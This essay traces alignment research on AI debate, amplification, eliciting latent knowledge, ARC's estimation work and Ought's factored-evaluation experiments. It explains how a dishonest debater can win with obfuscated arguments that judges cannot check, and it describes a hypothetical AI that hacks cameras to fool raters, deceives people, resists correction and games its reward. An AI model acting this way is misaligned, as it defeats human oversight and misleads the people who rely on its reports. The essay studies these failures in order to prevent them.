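Debaters also needed a way to express uncertainty that didn't reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the liar says 99.99%. A judge who rewards the higher figure whenever the claim is true will favour the liar 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the liar does worse on average, gaining only about 0.02 points on the honest debater when the claim is true and losing about 5.3 when it is false.

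### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

All of these repairs relied on the honest debater knowing where the mistake was. That assumption failed in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. As the liar, she built a case from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the case was wrong and could argue separately that its conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't say which step was mistaken.

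A year later, this had become the main finding. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which they called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which of the many steps contains the error.

Their recipe for building one starts with a false answer. The liar looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim has to be substantial enough to help the liar's case, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say. The liar asserts it, argues that the answer follows from it, then supports both steps the same way. After enough repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has collected so many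 useful false assumptions that the answer is easy to prove.

Formal logic gives an exact version. The liar wants to defend a false statement F. They choose a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, and claim that A is true and that if A is true, then F is true. An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So only the first claim is false if A is false, and only the second is false if A is true. Neither debater knows which claim is false.

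The liar can split each claim again. To defend A, they choose another 50% statement, B, and make two new claims: B implies A, and "B implies A" implies A. If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. The other claim can be split the same way. Each round of splitting doubles the number of claims but leaves exactly one false.

Two splits turn one claim into four. Suppose each round of a debate offers the honest debater these four branches, and there are five rounds. The full argument is a tree with 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 claims at the bottom, called leaves, and one of them is false. If the honest debater knew which one, they could lead the judge to it in five choices, and the liar would lose. But they don't know, so they have to guess, with a one in four chance of being right each round, or 1 in 1,024 (about 0.1%) over all five. If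 any guess is wrong, the judge checks a true claim, finds nothing wrong and rewards the liar.

The honest debater could truthfully tell the judge that the argument contains a flaw they can't find, but a liar can make the same complaint about a sound argument. Suppose the honest side has a correct argument with 1,024 necessary steps, and the liar says that one of them is wrong but admits to not knowing which. In both debates the judge sees a long argument, an opponent who claims it has a hidden flaw, and a leaf that looks fine. Liars win with obfuscated arguments if the judge accepts whatever nobody has refuted, and honest debaters lose with long ones if the judge doesn't.

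Checking more leaves doesn't help much. The judge would have to check 512 of the 1,024 to have an even chance of finding the false one, and debate was supposed to spare them from reading that much of the argument.

Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number known to be the product of two primes, but nobody knew which ones. A liar claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this by picking a number X and claiming that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which would be able to break the code. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this lie to work, because the honest side can prove with a standard test that the number isn't prime. Finding a mistake in that proof would clearly be much easier than finding the factors, so a judge could reasonably conclude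 that the proof would have been refuted if it were wrong.

Obfuscated and honest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. Barnes and Christiano drew trees of obfuscated arguments for questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. The trees of honest arguments they drew for comparison were also long and fragile. Two of them had around 30 claims when less than half the tree was complete. To side with the honest debater at a leaf, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is probably too much to ask of a person.

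An expert's own reasoning is usually shorter than the argument they can give a layperson. A physicist may feel sure of an answer because they have solved many similar problems and know which approaches tend to work. In a debate, they have to replace that experience with explicit steps, each simple enough for the judge. The resulting argument may be very long, and the physicist's intuition may not help them find a mistake in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) similarly argues that a computation short enough for an AI system to check may be too long for the system to write out in a form humans can check.

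This greatly reduced what debate could be relied on to do. Nobody had expected real debaters to have the unlimited computing power that the proofs assume, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that models could still handle huge arguments by representing problems in clever ways. They now called this hope overly optimistic. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, debate can be trusted only for problems in the class MA, which are roughly those for which one side can write out a complete proof that a checker using randomness can verify. For such problems, the debaters could just write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them. Barnes and Christiano still thought that debate could handle arguments too large for an unaided person, provided the arguments were small compared with the computation used in training.

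Amplification has a similar weakness. The person or model at the top may split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer. This looks much like a good split that gives the right answer, and telling the two apart may require unpacking the entire tree of sub-questions.

### How strong was the evidence?

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate could fail when the best moves are too hard to compute. In the human debates, people could often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language, and the result looked much like an honest argument. If that holds in general, it is a much more serious problem than an occasional hard case, because training would reward models for learning to do the same.

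The evidence for this observation was weak. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the obfuscated arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan that she and her colleagues had come up with some of these arguments, "eyeballed" them, and judged that a practised debater could get good at producing them. She called the finding "really not very solid" and said that other people shouldn't necessarily believe it and that she would like someone to test it properly.

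The logic example proves that such arguments exist, but not that a liar can find suitable 50% claims for any question, or that a judge will always miss that something is odd. An expert in mechanics may recognise a suspiciously roundabout argument, as Barnes did when she noticed that arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces. The honest side could then start a debate about whether the argument is suspicious. Barnes and Christiano thought this was the obvious next step, but worried that "this approach feels messy" is hard to justify to a layperson. It would be harder still in a field such as quantum physics, where the judge has no idea what a normal argument looks like.

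Better honest play might also help. An argument made of 1,024 necessary steps fails if any one is false, but an argument that rests on several independent lines of evidence can survive a few mistakes, so an opponent can't refute it merely by saying that there is a flaw somewhere. Years later, Barnes thought it plausible that her honest debaters had made too little use of such arguments. This is a gap in the evidence, because the team had put much of its effort into finding lies that would win debates.

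Irving and Askell had argued in 2019 that a failure in human debates would be easier to believe than a success, because alignment gets harder as systems get more capable. That reasoning gives the finding some weight despite the informal methods. If people can build these arguments after a little practice, models trained on millions of debates probably can too. The finding isn't decisive, because the honest model would also be more capable and might find flaws that no person could. A failure to reproduce it with people wouldn't be decisive either, since, as Barnes noted, people don't normally think in obfuscated arguments and might be bad at inventing them, whereas training could make a model very good at it.

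### Why the work stopped

Barnes and Christiano had left debate by 2021. They may have done so because the experiments had discouraging results, because they were waiting for better models, or because they had moved on to other work. The evidence for the first explanation is the most direct. They wrote that they had no fix for obfuscated arguments and that many important decisions probably depend on arguments too large or too fragile for debate to verify. Barnes told Filan that they had become "sufficiently convinced that this is a limitation" to turn to other things.

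They concluded that debate needed a second method to go with it, not that it was useless. Debate suits knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning. Models also pick up rules of thumb that worked on their training data, and a debater can't justify these without going back through the data. Christiano's idea for this second kind of knowledge was learning the prior, also called imitative generalisation, in which people assess an explicit account of what a model has learned from data. He and Barnes thought machine-learning experiments or theory would be better ways to study it than more experiments with people. Later theoretical work has also tried to repair debate itself.

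Their view of debate's purpose made it easier to stop here. Barnes said that she, and she thought Christiano, mostly did not expect anyone to train AI systems with debate, and expected to use something closer to amplification instead. Debate was easier to test with people, and a lie that wins a debate should correspond to a weakness in amplification. Barnes called the detailed rules "basically totally irrelevant" in one sense, because their purpose was to separate problems that a rule could fix from deeper ones. Rules could fix evasion and ambiguity but had not fixed obfuscated arguments, and more debates between people seemed unlikely to change that.

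The second explanation, that they were waiting for stronger models, fits the evidence poorly. Neither Barnes nor Christiano gave the weakness of language models as a reason for stopping, and OpenAI already had GPT-3 when they published the post on obfuscated arguments. In 2021 Barnes described her work as miscellaneous safety strategy, plus a few small machine-learning experiments related to imitative generalisation.

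Staff departures probably affected what happened next. Clearer Thinking (2024), a podcast, introduced Irving as a former leader of OpenAI's Reflection Team who had gone to DeepMind. The December 2020 post names only Barnes and Christiano as its researchers and thanks Irving for comments on drafts. Irving's departure can't alone explain the end of the human debates, because Barnes and Christiano produced their main result without him as a named member of the project. Christiano left after the post, in which he and Barnes had already pointed to a different line of research.

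When Filan asked in 2022 what had happened to debate, Irving answered, "I'm still doing that stuff." He said that he, Christiano and Amodei had turned to language at OpenAI because their safety methods involved people and machines talking problems through, and that he had continued this work at DeepMind. This does not explain why he changed employers. At DeepMind he worked on components that a full debate would need, including a language model that supports its answers with quotations a judge can check. He had not yet built a system for long, multi-round debates, and said that most of the major uncertainties remained.

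Irving, Barnes and Christiano all knew about the problem of obfuscated arguments but made different choices. Irving, who gave feedback on the post about it, went on building towards debate, while Barnes and Christiano left debate for other work. According to Barnes, Irving was more inclined than they were to think that something like debate would eventually be used to train real systems. Most likely, the negative result ended the human experiments, and Irving's departure was part of the reason OpenAI started no new debate project soon afterwards, since he had most wanted one. The link to his departure is an inference, because Barnes and Christiano explained only their own decisions, not OpenAI's.

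## What did the turn to theory promise, and what has it delivered?

In *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, Christiano said he had left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes how he did that work. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that he had put theory aside around 2016 to help get applied work going, and that his return to it did not stem from a new belief that the algorithms weren't ready.

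### Looking for stories of failure

Christiano wanted to prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between proposing a way to train AI systems and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces such a system or costs too much to compete with ordinary training. If he finds a story, he repairs or replaces the training method. Otherwise, he fills in more of the method's details, which usually makes a failure easier to see.

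Christiano rejected plain human feedback because nothing he knew about the world ruled out a story in which it fails. Suppose an AI system watches the world through cameras and predicts what they will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the system picks the plan whose video they would rate highest. If it understands the world better than the raters do, it may find a plan that hacks the cameras to show something pleasant but false. That video can look better than any real future, so the system picks that plan. Christiano didn't know whether or when this would happen.

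Amplification and debate give the raters assistants that point out what they missed, but he described how these methods could fail too. A network may learn how the world works from an enormous number of videos, through a search much larger than any it can run while answering a question. Nobody can then split that search into pieces for an assistant or a debater to explain. The network may have information about what is happening out of the cameras' view, but people cannot get that information through argument.

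The first argument for this approach is that researchers don't yet know enough about what neural networks learn, how they generalise, and how both change as networks grow. Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on the answers, but researchers can develop a technique that works whatever the answers are without waiting for them. Christiano also expected to make progress quickly, because it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to work out how it behaves in practice. He could also use extreme toy cases, since a method built for the worst case has to work in those too.

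He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If the search failed, he expected at least to identify simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable.

### Objections to the method

Many people found the failure stories unrealistic because real networks don't simulate physics atom by atom or deduce everything from a list of axioms. Christiano replied that powerful models will probably do some things like these, and that he had seen no alignment technique that works because a model is complicated. He saw little reason to expect a technique that fails on simple reasoning to work on messy reasoning.

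That explains why a toy story can expose a defect, but not why the defect must matter in systems that people build. A method that fails in some imaginable case can still work in all the real ones. Human feedback had failed Christiano's test by 2021, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT the next year. ChatGPT doesn't refute the camera story, which is about systems that understand far more than their raters. But one of Christiano's later estimates suggests that his test might reject many useful methods. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he guessed that existing methods of alignment and control have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He therefore thought that methods which fail his worst-case test could probably last that long in principle, although people might still apply them badly.

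In 2021 he answered that theory and applied work should go on in parallel. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even if theory succeeded, he expected applied work to need far more investment. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much effort to put into theory as a safeguard. Someone who thinks ordinary methods will probably work can still want a few people looking for one that doesn't depend on luck.

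One reader questioned the claim about speed. A single failure story is enough to reject a method, but accepting one means ruling out every plausible failure story, which may require the detailed understanding of behaviour that Christiano hoped to do without. Christiano answered that he could iterate quickly until failure stories became hard to find, and that the field was far from that point. This is a fair reply, but it means the approach is fast mainly at rejecting ideas.

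Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, asked how to tell when a story about how a proposal could fail is good enough. Nobody fully controls what a network learns, so a sufficiently vague story can rule out any proposal. Christiano answered that a story has to end with something bad happening and has to remain plausible as detail is added, such as what the model is thinking and why that leads it to cause harm. He agreed that deciding when to stop adding detail takes judgement. Shah liked the approach but didn't feel he could apply it himself. That is a drawback because the method is mainly used to judge other methods.

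Wei Dai, a cryptographer by background, asked Christiano why the history of cryptography hadn't made him more pessimistic, since systems with security proofs have turned out to be breakable. Christiano thought theorists could usually have described those attacks beforehand, and that the systems' builders hadn't cared enough. He added that he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases in which careful analyses had gone wrong in subtle ways.

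### From debate to latent knowledge

Barnes and Christiano hoped that imitative generalisation would reach the knowledge that a model can't justify step by step in a debate. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* starts from the problem that people can train a model only on questions they can answer. On all other questions, they depend on how the model happens to generalise.

Suppose people have labelled photographs of two bird species, all taken in summer, and want to sort winter photographs that they can't label themselves. An ordinary network might learn that one species appears in front of green leaves, which is useless in winter. Imitative generalisation searches instead for a set of notes, z, that a person could use to tell the birds apart. It looks for the notes with the highest value of

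log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P(z) is how plausible the person finds the notes z before seeing the data. The sum measures how well the person, using the notes, predicts the label yᵢ of each photograph xᵢ. The person then applies the best notes to winter photographs, and a model learns to imitate the answers. Notes about green leaves would fit the summer photographs, but a person would find them implausible as a guide to the species. For a realistic problem, the notes might be too long to read, so the person would need amplification or debate to consult them.

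Christiano soon had a failure story for this as well. Suppose the best notes describe the world as atoms and explain how to compute the camera's pixels from them. These notes would predict the video perfectly. Adding a note that identifies which clumps of atoms are people would make the notes longer, and so less plausible, without improving the predictions. The search would leave it out, and the person could predict every pixel without knowing whether anyone was hurt.

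He then found a flaw in his own story, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer itself. But a rougher model built from unfamiliar concepts would cause the same problem, so he went back to improving or replacing imitative generalisation. None of the work up to this point had required training a model.

The remaining problem became the subject of the first report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to find out what a model knows when its predictions don't show it. Its main example is the SmartVault, a building full of cameras and machinery that guards a diamond. A model called the predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief takes the diamond and feeds the cameras a recording of it, the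 video will look as if the diamond is still there. The predictor may have worked out that the diamond is gone, since it has to understand the theft to forecast the video.

One approach is to train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, but two different kinds of reporter would get all these cases right. One would translate the information in the predictor's internal state, while the other would work out what a person watching the video would believe and give that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and the trainers can't label those cases correctly.

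With more sensors and AI assistants, trainers could label some of the cases that used to fool them. But the second reporter would then learn to say what these better-informed trainers believe, and the two reporters would still give different answers about a theft clever enough to fool the trainers. A real network might learn to translate instead, perhaps because translating is simpler. The problem stays open because the worst-case method requires ruling out the possibility that the network learns the wrong reporter.

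The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the main contribution of *ARC's first technical report* (2021) as many possible approaches to eliciting latent knowledge and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard. ARC then offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. It reported evaluating 30 proposals from 25 people and awarding $70,000 to eight of them. It also published counterexamples to several more ideas. EleutherAI later studied the problem with trained models, and its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* said there was still no surefire method for solving it.

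### ARC's search for explanations

Another approach starts from the fact that the cameras normally show a diamond because there is one, but after the theft they show the same picture for a different reason. If a program could explain why the predictor usually expects to see a diamond, it could raise an alarm whenever that explanation didn't apply. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It requires a notion of "explanation" that a computer can work with, which ARC began to develop in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

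The presumption of independence means treating two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates it by asking what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. A reasonable first guess is half. Suppose someone checks 100 of these numbers and finds that 60 do. A pollster would estimate 60% for the whole billion. The estimator ARC wants would correct its answer for those 100 numbers and leave the rest at half, without a known reason for the others to resemble them. If the true fraction were far from half, ARC would expect there to be a structural reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice.

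This caution makes sense for a model that may be deceptive, because such a model could pass a thousand tests and misbehave on the next input, and anyone who extrapolates from the tests will miss it. ARC wants to analyse the model itself to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, even if no test has triggered one, and then to train the model to lower that estimate.

For some years the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no benchmark for judging whether its estimates were good enough. In 2023 it offered a prize for solving two problems about completing matrices, and it received useful submissions but no complete solution. *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced a clearer standard based on random sampling. Running a network on N random inputs and averaging the results gives an estimate whose expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's matching sampling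 principle is the conjecture that, for every type of network, some estimator does at least as well in the same time without extrapolating from samples, provided it has a short explanation of the network's structure.

Someone who understands a system's structure could sometimes estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe with far fewer runs than direct sampling needs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one catastrophe. Someone who knows the failures are independent can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

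ARC's first statement of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The corrected version requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the same network, too many for a short explanation to list all the answers. The principle still isn't fully formal, because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", its word for an estimate that comes from analysing structure, although its researchers say they can mostly recognise one.

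By this standard, ARC has made real but narrow progress since 2025. It found an estimator that competes with sampling at calculating how much of space is left after k random flat cuts, each of which removes half of space. The estimator adds one cut at a time and keeps a simple polynomial approximation of what remains. ARC then reported similar success with multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with random weights. The method tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations from one layer to the next, so it can estimate the average output without running the network on sample inputs. ARC made substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer.

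Fully trained networks are much harder, even tiny ones. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 parameters and handles lists of two. ARC calculated from its weights that it should fail about once in 13,000 tries, very close to its measured error rate. A 32-parameter network for lists of three took more effort, but ARC believes it more or less understands that one.

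The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that some of its neurons keep track of the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out. Using the same idea, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But it couldn't turn this partial understanding into an estimate of the original network's accuracy that is competitive with sampling, and it would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

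The rest of the plan is less developed. In the 2026 overview, an ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity said that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn a network's structure into advice for an estimator. ARC had also spent little time on real-world data or on deciding what behaviour to reward. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), the part that would catch the diamond thief, was mostly on hold, and the researcher wrote, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work". The problem that started ARC's research in 2021 therefore remains unsolved, and most of ARC's recent results concern a step that might come before a solution.

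Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and described its plan as two bets. He thought the first very likely to be true: everything a computation does has a good explanation. He gave less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimated that its work might lower total risk from 20% to 19.6%, and argued that few other projects of similar size could do as much.

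The 10% isn't directly comparable with the 25–50% estimate from 2021, which had no such deadline and was the chance of finding a method that looked sound on paper. The more useful change is that ARC can now more easily tell if its approach is failing. Christiano thought that if the bets were wrong, there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which would have been hard to say about the search for failure stories.

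### Repairing debate

Irving took theory in another direction, working with theoretical computer scientists to look for rules that would stop a liar from winning with an obfuscated argument. He did so partly because he and Christiano wanted different things from theory. In his reply to Shah, Christiano recalled that Irving had never been as worried about amplification's deeper problems, because Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice.

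*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. Its rules let an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computation, but the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form a human could judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) compare this to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of a large program works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

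Prover-estimator debate again lets the debaters go straight to the disputed point. Alice, the prover, answers a question and splits her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In earlier versions, Bob chose which claim to attack, so he lost if he couldn't find the false one.

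In the logic example from OpenAI's work, exactly one of the liar's two claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob no longer has to guess, because he can assign each claim a probability of 50%. Alice has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, but she doesn't know either. If neither of them can find a mistake, Bob wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can win this game on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is obfuscated, with not much more computing power than she has. The proof constructs his strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which works only once her strategy is fixed. They also proved that an honest Alice can beat any dishonest Bob, however much computing power he has, if she can split the question into claims that she can resolve and that form a stable argument.

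Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of individual claims don't greatly change the conclusion. Suppose an honest argument has 1,024 independent steps, all of them necessary, and each is 99.99% likely to be true, so the whole argument has about a 90% chance of being right. If Bob puts each step at 99% instead, that chance falls to about 1 in 30,000, although each of his figures is off by less than one percentage point. Alice would struggle to show that any single figure is unreasonable. Her argument therefore fails under the rules, as would a false one that looked the same.

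The honest debater needs only one stable argument, and the rules reward her for finding it. For example, a programmer could provide many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program survives even if a reviewer doubts any one of them. Barnes later suspected that her honest debaters in the physics experiments had relied too little on independent lines of evidence, and this theorem makes that suspicion precise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust an argument anyway if it depends on the exact combination of many rough judgements. That seems right for most everyday questions, but it is less reassuring for mathematics or engineering, where a long chain of necessary steps can be sound.

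The theorem has other limits. Its main results cover questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that a computer could check in reasonable time with access to human judgement. It assumes those judgements are correct. It describes what happens when the players use near-optimal strategies, but doesn't directly address whether training would lead real models to them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave empirical work to later research. The language-model experiments they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before this version of debate existed, so they can't show how well it works.

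### Which of these results needed stronger models?

Christiano's failure stories, imitative generalisation and the SmartVault are arguments on paper that researchers could have made in 2020 or earlier. Christiano wrote that the problem with very large argument trees "should have been obvious in advance", but that too many parts of the proposals might have been broken for him to examine each one properly. By early 2018 he believed that amplification needed some fundamental extra ingredient. Spending more time on theory then might have produced these results several years earlier.

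The debate theorem depended on an experiment with people, not language models. By December 2020, the physics debates had given theorists a specific failure to prevent. A repair appeared only in 2025 because the mathematics was hard and few people were working on it, not because of anything about language models. The first version of the main theorem also contained an error. It defined stability using each claim's conditional probability given the others, when it should have used each claim's own probability. Three later co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. Even if a theoretical argument is quick to produce, it can take a year to discover that it is wrong.

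ARC's results with random networks are mathematical, and its 432-parameter network would have been small even in 2018. In 2024, ARC did use language models to study how to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on that work, methods that use the model's internals beat naive sampling. ARC then moved to simpler networks with random weights. Much stronger models were available by then, but ARC was limited by the difficulty of understanding any network at all.

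Theorists now have a different use for stronger models, as research assistants. In 2026 ARC was hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible. This could be a reason to put off hard proofs until models can do them easily, but Christiano expected that in a crisis people would have little attention for new ideas, even with AI help. He also doubted that watching current methods fail would show how to replace them. In his view, a model that hacks into a company to earn a reward already has the same basic problem as one that might try to take over a government.

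Looking back at a 2016 post, Christiano wrote that he had focused too much on inventing new methods and had underrated scientific understanding. He now thought the large majority of alignment work should build that understanding, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods such as ARC's.

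## Why did Ought turn from experiments to a product?

Ought spent 2018 and 2019 having people solve problems in small pieces to test whether factored cognition works. It ended those experiments at the end of 2019 without a clear answer. It then built software for forecasters, which grew into Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. Most of the reasons Ought gave for preferring a product date from 2022, after it had built one, so they explain the choice less directly than the experiments do.

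### From doing a task to checking an answer

Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes two web apps for experiments with people. Mosaic was for recursive question-answering, in which a participant handles a question by passing sub-questions to other participants. Relay dropped that structure so that Ought could see how people chose to divide the work. In *Solving math problems by relay*, each person had about ten minutes on a problem before somebody else took over. One participant recalled that this format suited a problem about prime numbers because it clearly needed a fast test for primality, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

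In the early experiments, participants split up a task, delegated the parts and combined the results. In March 2019 Ought began splitting up the evaluation of answers instead, which it called factored evaluation. For example, a participant had to decide which of two proposed answers was better instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change from producing answers to evaluating them. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, nobody needs to rebuild that ability from small steps. Producing answers to interesting questions also took enormous trees of subtasks. Finally, if a model can't copy human demonstrations exactly, training it requires a way to tell which of its imperfect attempts is better, which evaluations provide, unlike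 demonstrations.

The new experiments resembled debate. A judge had to say what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the review. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to persuade the judge of a plausible wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new contest in which a different judge chose between the experts' two replies. Eventually a judge had to choose without asking more questions.

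By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending a combined 150-plus hours a week on these experiments, according to *Progress update October 2019* (2019). Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably, and the trees were still too big. In one extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single path through the tree, as in debate.

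Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win. Participants did invent tactics, but many of these suited only album reviews or the game's particular rules. Ought concluded that a few people with some background in probability and logic would have to design the strategies. This matters for amplification, which depends on people knowing how to split a question. OpenAI's researchers, who were running human debates at the same time, also ended up designing the rules themselves.

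Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or picked the wrong answer by accident, and a single mistake could let the dishonest expert win. Ought planned to give each step to several people and combine their answers.

People were doing this work because, in Ought's words, machine learning systems were "not advanced enough to do open-ended reasoning". Ought planned to automate their roles later and tested how close models were to filling them. It trained GPT-2 to split up questions such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. The system sent the parts to Google, combined the results and answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On a second task, the model had to plan numerical estimates, such as dividing a frog's volume by a cell's volume to find the number of cells in the frog. Its steps matched a person's 15% of the time. Ought called these results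 weak initial evidence that the approach was promising.

### Judging a movie review one step at a time

Ought's last published study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), tested whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step of it. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to consider the claim at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim whether or not it was true, using subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert picked quotes that undermined each step.

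Some judges saw only the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and had to say how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with the quotes for and against it. None of them saw the review or the other steps. The argument passed only if the judges found every step likely. The judge in a debate normally reads the whole exchange, so showing each judge only one step was a stricter test of factored cognition.

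Ought wrote 51 arguments about 51 reviews and collected 2,722 judgments. It compared three versions of each argument: the claim alone, the claim with quotes, and the claim with subclaims that each had quotes. The longest version had about four steps on average.

| What the judges saw | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 26 of 26 | 2 of 25 | 55% |
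| Claim and quotes | 24 of 26 | 9 of 25 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotes | 24 of 25 | 10 of 24 | 69% |

Someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 51%, so 69% is a modest gain. The method almost never accepted a false claim, the error Ought most wanted to avoid, but it rejected more than half of the true ones.

These figures also overstate accuracy, because Ought chose the scoring rules after seeing the data. At least four people judged each step, and Ought had to choose how to combine their answers and what cut-off to apply. The best rule for the longest arguments came close to taking the most sceptical judge's figure and requiring it to exceed 23%. Accuracy fell to just under 60% with the 25th percentile of the judgments and a cut-off of 50%, which seems at least as natural a rule, and to 55% with the median and a cut-off of 75%. The judges who saw no evidence also scored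 55% under the rule that gave them their highest score.

The rules mattered so much because people disagreed widely about the same step. Ought called the method brittle in its current form, even for arguments of one to five steps. Large trees need many correct judgments in a row, so this disagreement would be a problem for them unless clearer tasks or better-trained judges could reduce it.

The judges did catch some bad steps. Under the 25th-percentile rule, nine arguments for false claims contained a step that scored below 25%, compared with one argument for a true claim.

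Ought reviewed the mistakes by hand and found that in most of the false arguments that passed, judges had failed to notice that part of a claim had no evidence. One such argument was that a film featured high-school activists, with the words "kids" and "brats" quoted from Ebert's review as evidence. Ebert was describing immature people in their twenties. Anyone who had read the review could tell, since Ebert mentions that one of them is a college graduate, but the clues were scattered. The second expert knew what was wrong but couldn't explain it, because the rebuttal had to be a quote of at most 200 characters. Ought proposed letting experts make their own claims in rebuttals, which would probably have helped.

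Many true claims failed because the experts had built their arguments badly. Others failed because the evidence was spread across a passage and couldn't be reduced to short quotes. For example, a reviewer can make it obvious that a film is good by describing its scenes for a paragraph, without saying so in any one sentence. Ought expected larger trees of subclaims to handle such cases. That is possible, but the study gave no evidence for it, because it found no clear difference between arguments with subclaims and arguments with quotes alone. Some judges of the longer arguments had also seen more text. The study therefore couldn't show whether breaking arguments down further lets people answer harder questions.

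Ought disclosed other flaws in the study. Its employees, who knew the study's purpose, wrote the claims and picked ones that suited short arguments. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to prevent this and discarded judgments from people who said it had affected them.

### What happened after January 2020

The write-up presented the study as a foundation for larger ones, in which Ought wanted to try trees of depth five and claims about whole collections of books. A reader on the forum LessWrong later asked whether the write-up was the final update, since the results seemed inconclusive and nothing newer had appeared. It was in effect the last one, as Ought later announced that it had wrapped up its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and had since been building Elicit.

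Ought probably ended its experiments because it had learned that further progress with people would be slow. Progress required better strategies, more people per step and bigger trees all at once, and Ought had always intended to replace the people with models. Lack of money is an unlikely explanation, since Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) records a grant of $1,593,333 and still describes Ought as an organisation that researches factored cognition. GPT-3 can't explain the end of the experiments either, since it came out months later.

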